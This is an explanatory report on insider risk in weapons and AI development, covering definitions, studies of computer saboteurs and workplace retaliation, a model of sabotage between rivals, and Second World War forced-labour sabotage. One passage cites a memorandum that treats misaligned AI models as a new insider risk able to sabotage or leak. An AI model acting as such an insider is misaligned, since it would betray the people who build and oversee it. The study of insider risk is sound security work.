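# Sabotage, leaks and withheld effort by workers in weapons and AI development

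## What counts as a leak, as sabotage and as withheld effort?

People who build weapons or artificial intelligence (AI) systems have access that outsiders lack, and a few misuse it by damaging the product, passing its secrets to someone outside, or doing the job badly on purpose. Security specialists call this insider risk. Their knowledge of it comes from espionage cases, nuclear security, labour disputes, workplace psychology and, more recently, the AI companies. These fields define their terms differently. "Sabotage" can mean planting explosives on a reactor in one field and deliberately working slowly in another, so any figure for how often it happens depends on the definition used.

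### Where workers have access

Engineers first turn a military requirement into drawings, software and test plans. Factories then make the parts, or often buy them from outside suppliers, and assemble the weapon. Inspectors measure parts, test samples and sign for the finished weapon. The armed forces then store, maintain and repair it, sometimes for decades. A designer can copy or change the drawings, while a fitter handles only a few parts at a time. An inspector may not handle any parts but can still decide whether a bad one reaches a soldier. Maintenance crews have sole access to the weapon long after the factory has stopped tracking it.

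To build an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot, a company's staff first gather and filter very large collections of text, computer code and images. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called its weights. In a training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, software feeds this data through the function and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Further training shapes how the model behaves towards users. Evaluators inside and outside the company then test what the model can do and what harm it could cause. Finally, the company releases the model, either by letting customers send requests to its servers or by publishing the weights.

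Preparing data, writing the training code, running the chips, reading the weights and grading the tests each involve a different kind of access. At a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models of its time, one researcher may have several kinds.

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it, whereas building a missile from stolen drawings still takes a factory. An inspector can check a missile casting against its drawing, but there is no drawing for weights, so evaluators have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour.

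### Who is an insider?

The US government's definitions of insider risk cover people who have authorised access to information, buildings, equipment, networks or staff and who do something that can damage national security. The act can be malicious, careless or an honest mistake. Access can even consist of a "special understanding" of the organisation, which lets someone see where its systems and procedures are weak. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) collect these definitions in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum that aims to extend insider rules to AI models.

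Definitions of an insider differ on whether they include people who have left. According to the archived web page *Insider Threat Mitigation*, the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, counts any person "with authorized access". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who "has or had" access or knowledge, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. CISA's definition is better for weapons and AI because an engineer who has resigned still remembers the design, and perhaps a password. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists advice on "adverse employee separations", or departures on bad terms, among the additions.

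In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The person exploits legitimate access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. Their definition covers only wrongdoers, while the American definitions cover nearly everyone on the payroll, few of whom ever do harm.

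Calculating a base rate (how common something is in a whole population, before examining any individual) means dividing the number of people who betrayed an organisation by the number who had access to it. Access is still the safer basis for a definition, because it requires no judgement of character and covers workers whom nobody trusted to begin with. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, sites or information. This can be an employee, a contractor, or a former employee whose access or knowledge persists.

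### Three tests

We can distinguish most insiders' acts by what they harm (the secrecy of information, the product or the pace of the work), whether the worker acts openly or secretly, and whom the worker means to benefit.

| Act | What it harms | Open or hidden | Intended beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Secrecy | The information comes out; the source usually hides | The public, a cause, a faction inside the organisation, the leaker |
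| Trade-secret theft | Secrecy | Hidden | A rival firm, a state, the thief |
| Whistleblowing | Secrecy, if the report goes outside | Either | Whoever the wrongdoing or danger threatens |
| Sabotage | The product, or the system or process behind it | Usually hidden | An enemy, a cause, the saboteur |
| Withheld effort | Pace, and often quality | Open in a strike, hidden in a quiet go-slow | The workers themselves, or a cause |

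A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information to the press, the public or another outside party. Official American usage is narrower. Defense Department training material quoted by Pistillo and colleagues defines leaks as "deliberate disclosures of classified information to the media" and calls an accidental disclosure a "spill". That definition would exclude most leaks from technology companies, whose secrets are seldom classified.

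Other official usage is broader. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, treats leaks as one of five types of espionage, alongside spying for a foreign government and stealing trade secrets. She does so on legal grounds, because the authorities have increasingly handled leaks as espionage. But a total based on this definition counts newspaper sources together with agents of foreign intelligence services, although the two groups differ in whom they meant to benefit.

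Some leaks benefit the leaker's own superiors. The legal scholar David Pozen argued that the US government rarely enforces its leak laws partly because powerful officials share an interest in a permissive culture, according to a summary of his article by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013). A disclosure that a superior quietly welcomes still breaks the written rule, but it is hard to call it a betrayal. It is even harder to say how many such leaks belong in a count of "unauthorised" disclosures.

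Trade-secret theft also harms secrecy, but the thief takes the information to a rival firm, a state or their own next venture, and usually wants nobody else to see it. CISA counts intellectual property as stolen even when the thief came up with the idea, which matters because engineers change employers and take their own methods with them.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger in order to have it corrected. It can overlap with leaking. A worker who reports a cracked casting to the firm's safety board is whistleblowing but not leaking. If the worker sends the same report to a newspaper without permission, the disclosure is also a leak.

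Of the three terms, sabotage has been disputed the longest. The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), traced it to the French *sabot*, a wooden shoe, and to the slow, clumsy walk of someone wearing a pair. He wrote that French trade unionists first used the word for passive resistance, and that American newspapers and others who wanted to discredit organised labour gave it the sense of destruction by fire and explosives. He preferred the definition "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase then used by the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union. By that definition, any strike is sabotage, and so is a lockout or a manufacturer's decision to run a plant at half capacity to keep prices up.

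CISA's definition, which covers damaged facilities and deleted code, is closer to the newspapers', but it also includes "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures". A technician who skips a check to cause harm is a saboteur under this definition, even if he breaks nothing himself.

Psychologists who study work have proposed finer categories. Fan, Wider and Chan (2023), in *The brief introduction to organizational citizenship behaviors and counterproductive work behaviors*, review a scheme with five: abuse of colleagues, theft, sabotage, "production deviance" and withdrawal. In this scheme, sabotage is deliberately destroying or damaging the employer's property. Production deviance is doing one's tasks wrongly or slowly on purpose, and withdrawal is putting in less time than the job needs, for instance by taking long breaks. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that production deviance and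 withdrawal look much alike, and that some studies define sabotage more broadly to include slow production and even malicious rumours.

Sabotage is best defined narrowly, because it and withheld effort need different remedies. Inspection may catch a damaged part, but it will not catch a design team working at two-thirds of its speed. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a product, system or process by someone who means it to fail or be delayed. Withheld effort is deliberately doing less or worse work than one could, without directly damaging anything. It includes strikes, secret go-slows and working to rule, in which staff do exactly what the contract and the rules require and nothing more. Veblen's evidence on strikes and slowdowns belongs under withheld effort, although he called it sabotage.

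### Motives

Motive is separate from the intended beneficiary. An engineer who sells a design to a competitor may want the money or want to hurt the manager who passed him over, and the competitor gains either way.

Security manuals focus on grievance as a motive. CISA describes insiders who want to "get even" after a dismissal or a missed promotion. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, attribute many of the known acts of nuclear sabotage to disgruntled workers. They single out two cases, an apparent attack on a diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012 and a much earlier explosion on a reactor's pressure vessel. In both, the aim seems to have been to send management a message, not to spread radioactivity.

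*The Dimensionality of Counterproductivity* (Spector, Fox and colleagues, 2006) combined three studies and found that sabotage and abuse of others were most strongly related to anger and stress. Withdrawal was related to boredom and being upset, while theft was not related to any emotion. These correlations come from ordinary jobs and cannot show that the anger came first, but they give a reason to examine the causes of each act separately.

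A worker may also act from conscience, believing that the project is wrong or that the employer is hiding a danger. Pistillo and colleagues note that the official definitions still count an insider who thinks the action is righteous. Coercion appears less often in the literature, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on vetting, because people who could pass any background check can still be coerced. Bunn and Sagan describe a case in Northern Ireland in 2004, when thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers, forced the managers to open a vault that neither could have opened alone, and left with £26 million.

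Money and recruitment by a state are the classic motives for spying. Herbig examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Among the 67 who began after 1989, money was a motive for 28 per cent, down from 45 per cent in the 1980s, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent received no payment, and 60 per cent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited six in ten of the others, and family or friends recruited the rest, so a state's recruiters started roughly a quarter of the whole group. Recruitment is a route into spying, and the recruiter still has to appeal to a person's desire for money, loyalty, resentment or fear. These figures come from public records of known offenders and mostly concern passing secrets to foreign governments, so they are a weak guide to why someone would spoil a product.

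### Hard cases

An engineer's silence about a fault in a guidance unit can look like sabotage, because the product suffers and the silence is hidden, but the engineer did not cause the fault. If he keeps quiet because he resents the firm and has decided to do no more than he must, he is withholding effort. If he fears blame or assumes that someone else has reported the fault, he is neither withholding effort nor committing sabotage, and the firm has an ordinary safety problem. If he then signs a certificate that the unit is sound, hoping that it will fail, he commits sabotage by corrupting the inspection. Under CISA's wording, his conduct would count as sabotage earlier, once he broke a procedure in order to do harm.

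In the next case, a researcher at an AI company tells an outside safety evaluator more than the company wanted. Only secrecy is at risk. The researcher may intend to help the public, or to help the company get a better evaluation. Whether the conversation is a leak depends on what the researcher was permitted to share, which job descriptions tend to leave vague. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of them replied that talking to the evaluator was his job. A researcher who shares more than permitted in order to get a danger corrected is both leaking and whistleblowing. Hiding the channel, for example by using a private messaging account, makes an employer more suspicious but doesn't settle whether the content was off limits.

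The hardest case is a prisoner who assembles a rocket badly. Guards at Germany's V-2 factory suspected concentration-camp prisoners of doing this. Such a prisoner has access, so he is an insider under the American definitions. Martin and Mercer's definition does not fit him, because nobody trusted him and he therefore betrayed no trust. If he spoils a joint so that the rocket will fail, he is a saboteur whose act serves his captors' enemies. If he works as slowly and poorly as he dares to save his strength, he is withholding effort. If he is starving, untrained and exhausted, he may be doing the best work he can. The rocket may fail in the same way in all three cases. His intention would distinguish them, but he has every reason to hide it.

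## What turns a discontented worker into a saboteur?

Saboteurs have good reason to hide their intentions, so researchers usually reconstruct them afterwards from the records of those who got caught. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, did this for computer sabotage. Their *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which current or former staff or contractors set out to sabotage an organisation through its computers, or to harm someone in it.

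### Forty-nine cases

The researchers found their cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's investigations of computer fraud. All 49 took place in the United States, in sectors that the government counted as critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications and government. The researchers left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. They used investigators' files, court records and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to the moment the insider first had the idea. They interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecution bodies, but only one of the saboteurs.

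Most of the insiders knew the systems well, as 86 per cent had technical jobs. Fifty-nine per cent had left the organisation before they attacked it, and employers had dismissed about half of those. Only one of the 49 cases came from the defence industry, but it was among the most expensive. A manufacturer dismissed a system administrator who resented his shrinking role and had abused his colleagues. Code he had planted then deleted the only remaining copy of the firm's production software. The firm estimated its losses at more than $10 million and laid off some 80 people. Losses of $20,000 or less were far more common, affecting 42 per cent of the organisations.

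In 92 per cent of the cases, a specific event or series of events, not necessarily at work, triggered the insider's actions. Keeney and colleagues concluded that a negative event at work triggered most of the acts. The work events they list are losing the job (47 per cent), a dispute with a current or former employer (20 per cent) and a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). Eighty-five per cent of the insiders already had a grievance, nearly always about work, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the incidents.

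Eighty-five per cent of the insiders held a grievance, but other people had regarded only 57 per cent as disgruntled. This suggests that at least a quarter of the saboteurs had a grievance but did not seem disgruntled to anyone around them.

Eighty per cent of the insiders had also drawn attention by lateness, absence, arguments, poor work or similar behaviour. In 31 per cent of the cases someone else, most often a coworker, knew something of the plan. One technician threatened in an email to his employer to do an unwelcome task with "very little effort and no attention to detail". He later resigned, and the owner let him keep an email account as a paying customer. Several weeks afterwards he deleted the company's billing system. The study cannot show how many workers make such threats but never commit sabotage.

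The researchers excluded people who were mainly after money or information, which raised the share of saboteurs in their sample who wanted revenge. They also spoke to only one saboteur, so their account of what the others felt comes largely from employers, investigators and the courts.

### A path in four steps

Psychologists have tried to arrange such findings into a sequence. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes four elements that build up before a hostile act.

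The path to sabotage begins with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem or another condition that affects judgement, a personality that makes it hard to get along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests. A personal, professional or financial stressor then adds pressure, such as a death in the family, a bad review or debt. The person next behaves in ways that worry colleagues, for example by breaching security rules or quarrelling. Finally, managers respond poorly. They may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person in a way that makes matters worse. By this stage the person may already be planning the act.

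Shaw and Sellers illustrate the last element with a chief information officer who had used his position to monitor executives' communications. His company dismissed him, and several years later he began hacking into its systems. When he was caught, he said his motive was the rude and angry way security staff had treated him. He had an interest in blaming the company, but managers can at least control how they dismiss people.

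A person can leave the path at any point. Shaw and Sellers stress that few people with the predispositions ever commit a hostile act. They add that very few employees show all the factors, and that a good intervention can stop even those who do. They suggest giving points for each factor so that investigators know where to look first, but acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

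Some of the evidence for the model is weaker than its tidy order suggests. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished manuscript from 2010 for the claim that the factors accumulate in roughly this order, and later in the article they list the order as a hypothesis for researchers to test. They also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems, but the figures from Keeney and colleagues imply a much smaller share. If 59 per cent of the saboteurs were former employees and employers had fired 48 per cent of those, dismissed workers made up about 28 per cent of the total, or 32 per cent including those laid off.

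Shaw and Sellers also assert that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". As evidence, they note that 30 per cent of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had been arrested before. But 70 per cent had not, and we cannot tell whether 30 per cent is high without knowing the arrest rate among their colleagues.

Davis Lu's case shows the model's uses and limits. Lu joined Eaton, an American power-management company, in 2007 and worked there as a software developer. According to the US Justice Department, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to systems. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and kept colleagues from logging in. He had also prepared a "kill switch" that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. Eaton disabled it in September 2019, and thousands of employees around the world lost access.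 Prosecutors put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which the defence disputed. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to three years of supervised release and four years in prison, compared with a longest prison term of 41 months in the 2005 study.

The reorganisation looks like a stressor, and the loss of his account triggered the worst of the damage, which fits the warning about dismissals. But a more considerate dismissal would have triggered the same code. To prevent a case like this, managers have to act earlier, when they cut someone's responsibilities, or have another engineer check what that person can install.

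### Unfair treatment

Unlike files on saboteurs, surveys of whole workforces include people who were treated badly and did nothing. In *Retaliation in the Workplace*, Skarlicki and Folger (1997) surveyed workers at a factory in the south central United States that had no union and no history of unrest. Of the 240 workers given questionnaires, 167 returned usable responses.

The workers rated three kinds of fairness. Distributive justice concerns what people receive, in this case pay. Procedural justice concerns how the company makes decisions, for instance whether it uses accurate information and lets employees object. Interactional justice concerns personal treatment, such as whether a supervisor listens, explains decisions and shows respect.

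Skarlicki and Folger asked two groups of seven shop-floor workers for examples of retaliation they had seen. The final list had seventeen behaviours, including deliberately damaging equipment, working slowly, taking supplies home and gossiping about the boss. Workers then reported how often a randomly assigned colleague on their shift had done each one in the past month, so the study didn't rely on people to confess.

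Workers who felt unfairly treated retaliated more. Retaliation had a correlation of −0.44 with fair pay, −0.53 with fair procedures and −0.54 with fair treatment by the supervisor. Squared, these correlations mean that each kind of fairness, taken alone, accounts for about 19 to 29 per cent of the differences in retaliation between workers. These are strong relationships for a study of behaviour at work.

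The link between unfair pay and retaliation also depended on the other two kinds of fairness. When procedures and personal treatment were both poor, each one-point drop in pay fairness on a five-point scale went with a rise of 0.38 points in retaliation. When either was good, the researchers found no significant link between pay and retaliation. Good procedures and a respectful supervisor each seemed to make up for the lack of the other. An employer that cannot raise pay may therefore still be able to prevent some of the retaliation that low pay would provoke.

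These results describe a mixture of mostly minor acts, which Skarlicki and Folger combined because sabotage and theft are each too rare to analyse well separately. Yet deliberate damage to equipment or the work process scored 1.58 on a scale where 1 meant never, higher than long breaks at 1.40. That is surprising for the most serious act on the list, and colleagues may sometimes have mistaken accidents for sabotage. The survey also covered only one plant at one point in time. Unfair treatment may have caused the retaliation, but supervisors may also have been harsher with workers who already caused trouble.

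A study of theft gives a better idea of cause and effect. *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable* (Charness and Levine, 2004) describes the psychologist Jerald Greenberg's comparison of workplaces during a temporary 15 per cent pay cut. The theft rate doubled at one workplace but did not rise at another, where managers gave a convincing explanation for the cut. The cut came first, so the thefts could not have caused it. The workers may have been punishing the firm or taking back what they thought it owed them.

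*Sabotage in the workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2002) found that injustice was the most common cause of sabotage. Workers who had been treated disrespectfully were more likely to retaliate, while those who felt they had received less than their fair share were more likely to try to correct the imbalance. They usually targeted whoever had wronged them, and this pattern was stronger when the target was the organisation than when it was an individual. *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment* (Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker, 2008) similarly found that, among 358 customer service workers, those whom customers treated unfairly were more likely to sabotage customers.

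Ambrose and colleagues also found that the effects of the three kinds of injustice added up, so sabotage was more severe when a worker had suffered more of them. In the factory study, by contrast, one kind of fairness could make up for the lack of another. Both results can be true, because one concerns how severe an act of sabotage is and the other how often workers retaliate in any way. The severity result is less certain, because the conference version of the study, *Sabotage in the Workplace* (Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke, 2000), supported the other three hypotheses but not the one about severity.

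Most resentful workers have easier ways to get even than breaking something. Charness and Levine surveyed people about invented cases of misconduct at work. Respondents found retaliation more acceptable when it involved failing to do something rather than actively doing harm, and when it matched the original wrong. They judged damage to property the least acceptable act. Managers and older people were typically less tolerant of sabotage, and union members slightly more tolerant. These attitudes would steer an angry engineer towards withholding effort, although what people approve of in a questionnaire can differ from what they do. The risk of dismissal would have the same effect, since an employer can prove deliberate damage more easily than a lack of effort.

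### Rivalry for a prize

A worker with no grievance may also sabotage a colleague because they are competing for the same promotion. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them for each unit of output, provided that they are indifferent to risk. Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) added that a worker can win such a contest by making a rival produce less, as well as by producing more.

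Suppose that two equally able workers compete. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. Each chooses an amount of sabotage, s, which raises the chance of winning, p, but has a cost, c, in time, unease and the risk of getting caught. Each worker continues until the cost of a little more sabotage equals what it adds to the expected prize:

marginal cost of s = (W₁ − W₂) × marginal gain in p

If the prize gap widens, both workers do more sabotage. They do less if luck plays a larger part in who wins, because a given amount of damage then shifts the odds less.

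For example, suppose the prize gap is $20,000 and luck can favour either worker by up to 50 units of output, with every value equally likely. Destroying one unit of the rival's output then raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $200. If the marginal cost of sabotage is $20 times the number of units already destroyed, the worker stops at 10 units, where the marginal cost reaches $200. With a gap of $40,000, each unit is worth $400 and the worker stops at 20. The rival makes the same calculation, so both still have an even chance of winning and neither gains from the damage.

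The firm offers the same prize because it also encourages honest work. Suppose the marginal cost of producing is $10 times the number of units already made, and each surviving unit is worth $300 to the firm. Pay has to cover the workers' costs, or they would go elsewhere.

| Prize gap | Units each worker makes | Units each loses to the rival | Value of the rest | Each worker's costs | Net gain per worker |
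|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | 5 | $1,500 | $750 | $750 |
| $20,000 | 20 | 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | 40 | 20 | $6,000 | $12,000 | −$6,000 |

In this example, the possibility of sabotage lowers the best gap from $30,000 to $10,000. Lazear used this reasoning to explain why firms may keep pay fairly equal among people who could harm one another's work. The prize need not be money. At ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, an intern who tampered with colleagues' AI training was reportedly unhappy about the allocation of computing resources.

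Lazear's model assumes that workers weigh the consequences, but many saboteurs apparently don't. Keeney and colleagues reported that 85 per cent of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences of their actions could be. Charness and Levine note that in laboratory games, too, people sometimes give up their own money to make someone else lose more, typically after that person has acted selfishly. The model therefore fits a calculating rival better than an angry ex-employee. Such a rival may seem content, so an employer that watches only for discontent will miss him.

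### How many discontented workers become saboteurs?

In the 2005 study, 57 per cent of known saboteurs seemed disgruntled. An employer with a disgruntled worker needs to know what share of disgruntled workers become saboteurs. That can't be worked out from saboteurs' files alone, because it also depends on how many people at the same organisations were just as unhappy and damaged nothing. If 57 per cent of all the saboteurs' colleagues also seemed disgruntled, disgruntlement would not help identify saboteurs. If only 5 per cent did, it would be a real warning sign, though most of that 5 per cent might still be harmless.

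Studying more saboteurs does not solve this problem. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) modeled how sabotage develops using 54 cases from a collection of 150 insider computer crimes. The extra cases make the percentages somewhat steadier, but the collection still contains only offenders.

Known saboteurs may not be typical of all saboteurs. Organisations may keep cases quiet because the damage was small, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity. In the 2005 study, 90 per cent of the insiders faced criminal charges, a share that reflects where the researchers looked for cases. Investigators may also first suspect a worker with a well-known grudge. Collections of known cases are less likely to include a patient saboteur who works for a foreign state or makes the damage look like an ordinary fault.

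Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives. Of those who could tell inside from outside attacks, 29 per cent reported at least one known or suspected electronic crime by an insider in 2003. That figure counts organisations rather than workers and covers many offences besides sabotage, so it doesn't show what share of workers commit sabotage.

To find out what share of discontented workers become saboteurs, researchers would have to follow a whole workforce over time, record who felt wronged before any sabotage occurred, and then count deliberate damage among both the discontented and the contented. They would need a very large workforce because serious sabotage is rare. For the same reason, most people who showed even a good warning sign would be innocent.

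## Did sabotage by workers weaken German weapons in the Second World War?

Many of the people who built German weapons in the Second World War were forced to do so, which gave them a strong reason to sabotage their work. The historian Peter Hayes estimates in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004) that about 13 million people worked for Nazi Germany under duress. Foreigners, most of them forced labourers, made a quarter of the German army's tanks and a quarter of its projectiles in 1944, according to the film *Forced Laborers in Wartime Germany (1939–45)*, published by German History in Documents and Images. If even a small share of these workers had managed to sabotage their work, German weapons could have suffered badly. The evidence of sabotage includes a famous story about a bomber, police statistics and the history of a rocket factory.

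### Eleven empty shells

On 30 July 1943 an American B-17 bomber called *Tondelayo* flew to Kassel, in central Germany, to attack aircraft-engine works. German fighters fired 20 mm explosive shells at it. The crew knew a shell had hit a fuel tank without blowing up the aircraft, and they considered it a miracle.

The navigator, Elmer Bendiner, explained in his 1980 memoir, *The Fall of Fortresses*, that the tank had held eleven unexploded shells. When armourers opened them, they found no explosive, but one contained a rolled-up note in Czech: "This is all we can do for you now."

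Bendiner had heard this only two years earlier. Lewis, in *The B-17 'miracle'*, traces the story to Bohn Fawkes, one of the bomber's pilots. In this account, Fawkes asked about the hit on the morning after the raid, and the ground crew told him about the eleven shells. They had sent the shells to the armourers, but an intelligence officer had then taken them away. Fawkes pestered the officer, who eventually told him that the armourers had found the shells empty and swore him to secrecy. Fawkes told Bendiner thirty-five years later. Lewis cites no statement by the armourers or the officer and no wartime document.

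Later versions tell the story with more certainty and less accuracy. HistoryNet leaves out Fawkes and the officer, calls Bendiner the bombardier, and attributes the empty shells to a Czech prisoner of war. A version that circulated online added to the note a sentence about the folly of using Jewish slave labour. TruthOrFiction.com's *The Fall of Fortresses by Elmer Bendiner* (2014) reports that the fact-checking site's staff checked a copy of the memoir and found only the note's first sentence. They labelled the rest of the story "Truth!", but their check establishes only that Bendiner wrote it.

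The evidence that the fuel tank was hit is fairly strong, because the whole crew talked about it at the time. The claim that the shells were empty depends on Fawkes's memory of what the officer said. A factory mistake could also have left shells empty, so the case for sabotage depends on the note, which Fawkes apparently knew of only from the officer.

If the story is true in every detail, someone spoiled at least eleven shells, probably from the same batch. We can't tell from this what share of German shells had no explosive in them. Armourers could examine only the bombers that came home, and a B-17 hit in the fuel tank by eleven working shells would not have returned.

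### The V-2 factory

Historians know much more about the factory that assembled the V-2, the first ballistic missile used in war. After British bombers attacked the rocket research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains. A state-owned company, Mittelwerk, ran the factory, and the SS supplied prisoners from a new concentration camp, Dora, later the main camp of the Mittelbau system. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* gives Mittelwerk's workforce as five to six thousand prisoners and two to three thousand German civilians, who worked in two 12-hour shifts, six days a week.

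The SS picked the best-educated and most technically qualified prisoners to work on the assembly line for Germany's most advanced weapon. Michael Neufeld, a historian of the German rocket programme and a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, writes that nearly all the prisoners in semi-skilled jobs were French and Belgian Resistance fighters.

The first V-2s left the assembly line in late December 1943. Output rose slowly in the spring and quality was poor. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, "often with little proof", according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Neufeld, in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, likewise writes that the accusations could be right or wrong. Counting these hangings would therefore measure accusations rather than confirmed sabotage, and only remnants of the camp's and the company's records survive. The largest hangings for which exact figures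 exist took place in March 1945, when the SS hanged 57 Soviet prisoners on one day and 30 on each of two later days. These followed an attempted breakout from the camp's prison, so they provide little evidence about sabotage.

The museum's article concludes that prisoners did attempt sabotage, mostly as individuals, but that this does not explain why V-2s failed so often. The missile was full of technical problems. Neufeld also describes the V-2, the V-1 cruise missile and Germany's new jet and rocket fighters as too premature and flawed to have a decisive effect on the war. The two judgements are not independent, because Neufeld also wrote the museum's overview of the camp, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Historical Background*. He wrote it with the benefit of Jens-Christian Wagner's *Produktion des Todes* (2001), which he calls the standard work. Wagner's research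 also shows that most Mittelbau prisoners did not make weapons, contrary to the common picture of the camp as mainly a weapons factory. Of about 40,000 prisoners in the camp system in March 1945, fewer than 6,000 at the main camp, along with those at a few small subcamps, worked in production. Most of the others dug tunnels, put up buildings or were too ill to work, so they had no opportunity to sabotage missiles.

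It is hard to tell how many of the failures were due to sabotage and how many to exhaustion or a bad design. A missile that blew up left little evidence of who had assembled it or how. Comparing the V-2s from Mittelwerk with those from Peenemünde, where engineers had developed the missile, would not clearly separate these causes, because Peenemünde also used camp prisoners.

Conditions for the assembly workers improved in the spring of 1944, when the SS moved them from the tunnels to barracks, and by September the factory was producing 600 to 700 missiles a month. Better rest probably helped, but the workers had also gained practice and the design had matured. In November the Gestapo, the secret police, broke up the prisoners' resistance leadership. If organised sabotage had been holding production back, output should then have risen, yet it seems to have stayed about the same. This is only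 weak evidence that organised sabotage had not been limiting production, because prisoners acting alone could have continued, and a count of finished missiles does not show how many worked.

Mittelwerk never reached its target of 900 missiles a month, but that too can be explained without sabotage. Political decisions repeatedly disrupted production, partly because the missile took so long to mature, and an aircraft-engine manufacturer took over more than 40 per cent of the tunnels. On this evidence, the immature design did the most damage, and exhaustion probably added to it. Sabotage took place, but nobody has shown that it changed the V-2's effect on the war.

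### Arrests and idling

The Gestapo's arrest figures, which Lewis takes from the historian Detlev Peukert's *Inside Nazi Germany*, cover far more workplaces. In December 1941 the Gestapo recorded 7,408 arrests for refusal to work and 2,043 for "opposition". Foreign workers were the largest group among those arrested.

Lewis adds that Germany then had about a third as many foreign workers as in the summer of 1944, when it had just under 8 million, which makes roughly 2.6 million. If all 7,408 people arrested for refusing to work that month had been foreigners, the police would have arrested only about one foreign worker in 350. Some of those arrested were Germans, so the true rate was lower.

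The 7,408 arrests were not all for sabotage, since they include arrests for refusing to work, which is withheld effort. Lewis notes that German authorities usually punished slow work as "idling" but often came to regard it as sabotage. In some respects the figures are too low, because they leave out everyone who worked slowly without getting caught. They are a better measure of what the police noticed and chose to punish than of how many people tried to weaken German weapons.

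Slow work was not always resistance, either. Hayes and colleagues describe forced labour that hardly paid for itself. In 1941 the managers of Philipp Holzmann, a construction company, calculated that moving stone with prisoners of war cost more than with free German workers. At the factory that the chemicals company IG Farben built near Auschwitz, a huge force of slave labourers did only about 15 per cent of the construction work. Hunger, illness and lack of training can account for much of this low output.

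Some prisoners and workers organised sabotage. Lewis describes a group at Siemens-Schuckertwerke in Berlin, where about 500 Jewish people had to work in an aircraft parts factory. Heinz Birnbaum, a young toolmaker whom the firm had made a sub-foreman, looked for colleagues who would help him stop machines and spoil measurements so that jobs had to be redone. Nobody could do this often without attracting attention, so he recruited as many helpers as he could.

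With more helpers, the group could do more damage, but the police also had more people to catch and question. Birnbaum's friend Herbert Baum later began working with Robert Uhrig, another toolmaker, whose network carried out small acts of sabotage at factories in several cities. The authorities eventually uncovered both groups and executed many of their members. Lewis does not estimate how many aircraft parts Germany lost or received late.

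### The heavy-water plant

Jomar Brun, a chemical engineer, had more power to interfere with production than any prisoner on an assembly line. He had helped plan and run the world's first industrial heavy-water plant, at Vemork in Norway, for the company Norsk Hydro. Heavy water is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. German scientists wanted to use it in a nuclear reactor to slow neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, so that each split would set off another in a chain reaction. Within a month of invading Norway in April 1940, Germany ordered the plant to increase its output fivefold.

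Popular histories credit Brun with secretly contaminating the plant's equipment to hold back production. How much heavy water Germany lost as a result is uncertain. Any such sabotage by Brun must have ended before the first Allied operation against the plant in November 1942, because by then he was in London helping the British to plan it.

Brun's information was probably more valuable than his contamination of the heavy water. According to Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark*, he was the most important of the contacts at the plant who sent photographs and sketches to London. In February 1943 nine Norwegian soldiers entered the plant at night and blew up the heavy-water cells without losing a man. They destroyed 500 kilograms of heavy water, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *Four high-risk operations*. Production stopped for five months. Joachim Rønneberg, who led the raid,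 later attributed its success to exceptionally good intelligence rather than to the qualities of his men.

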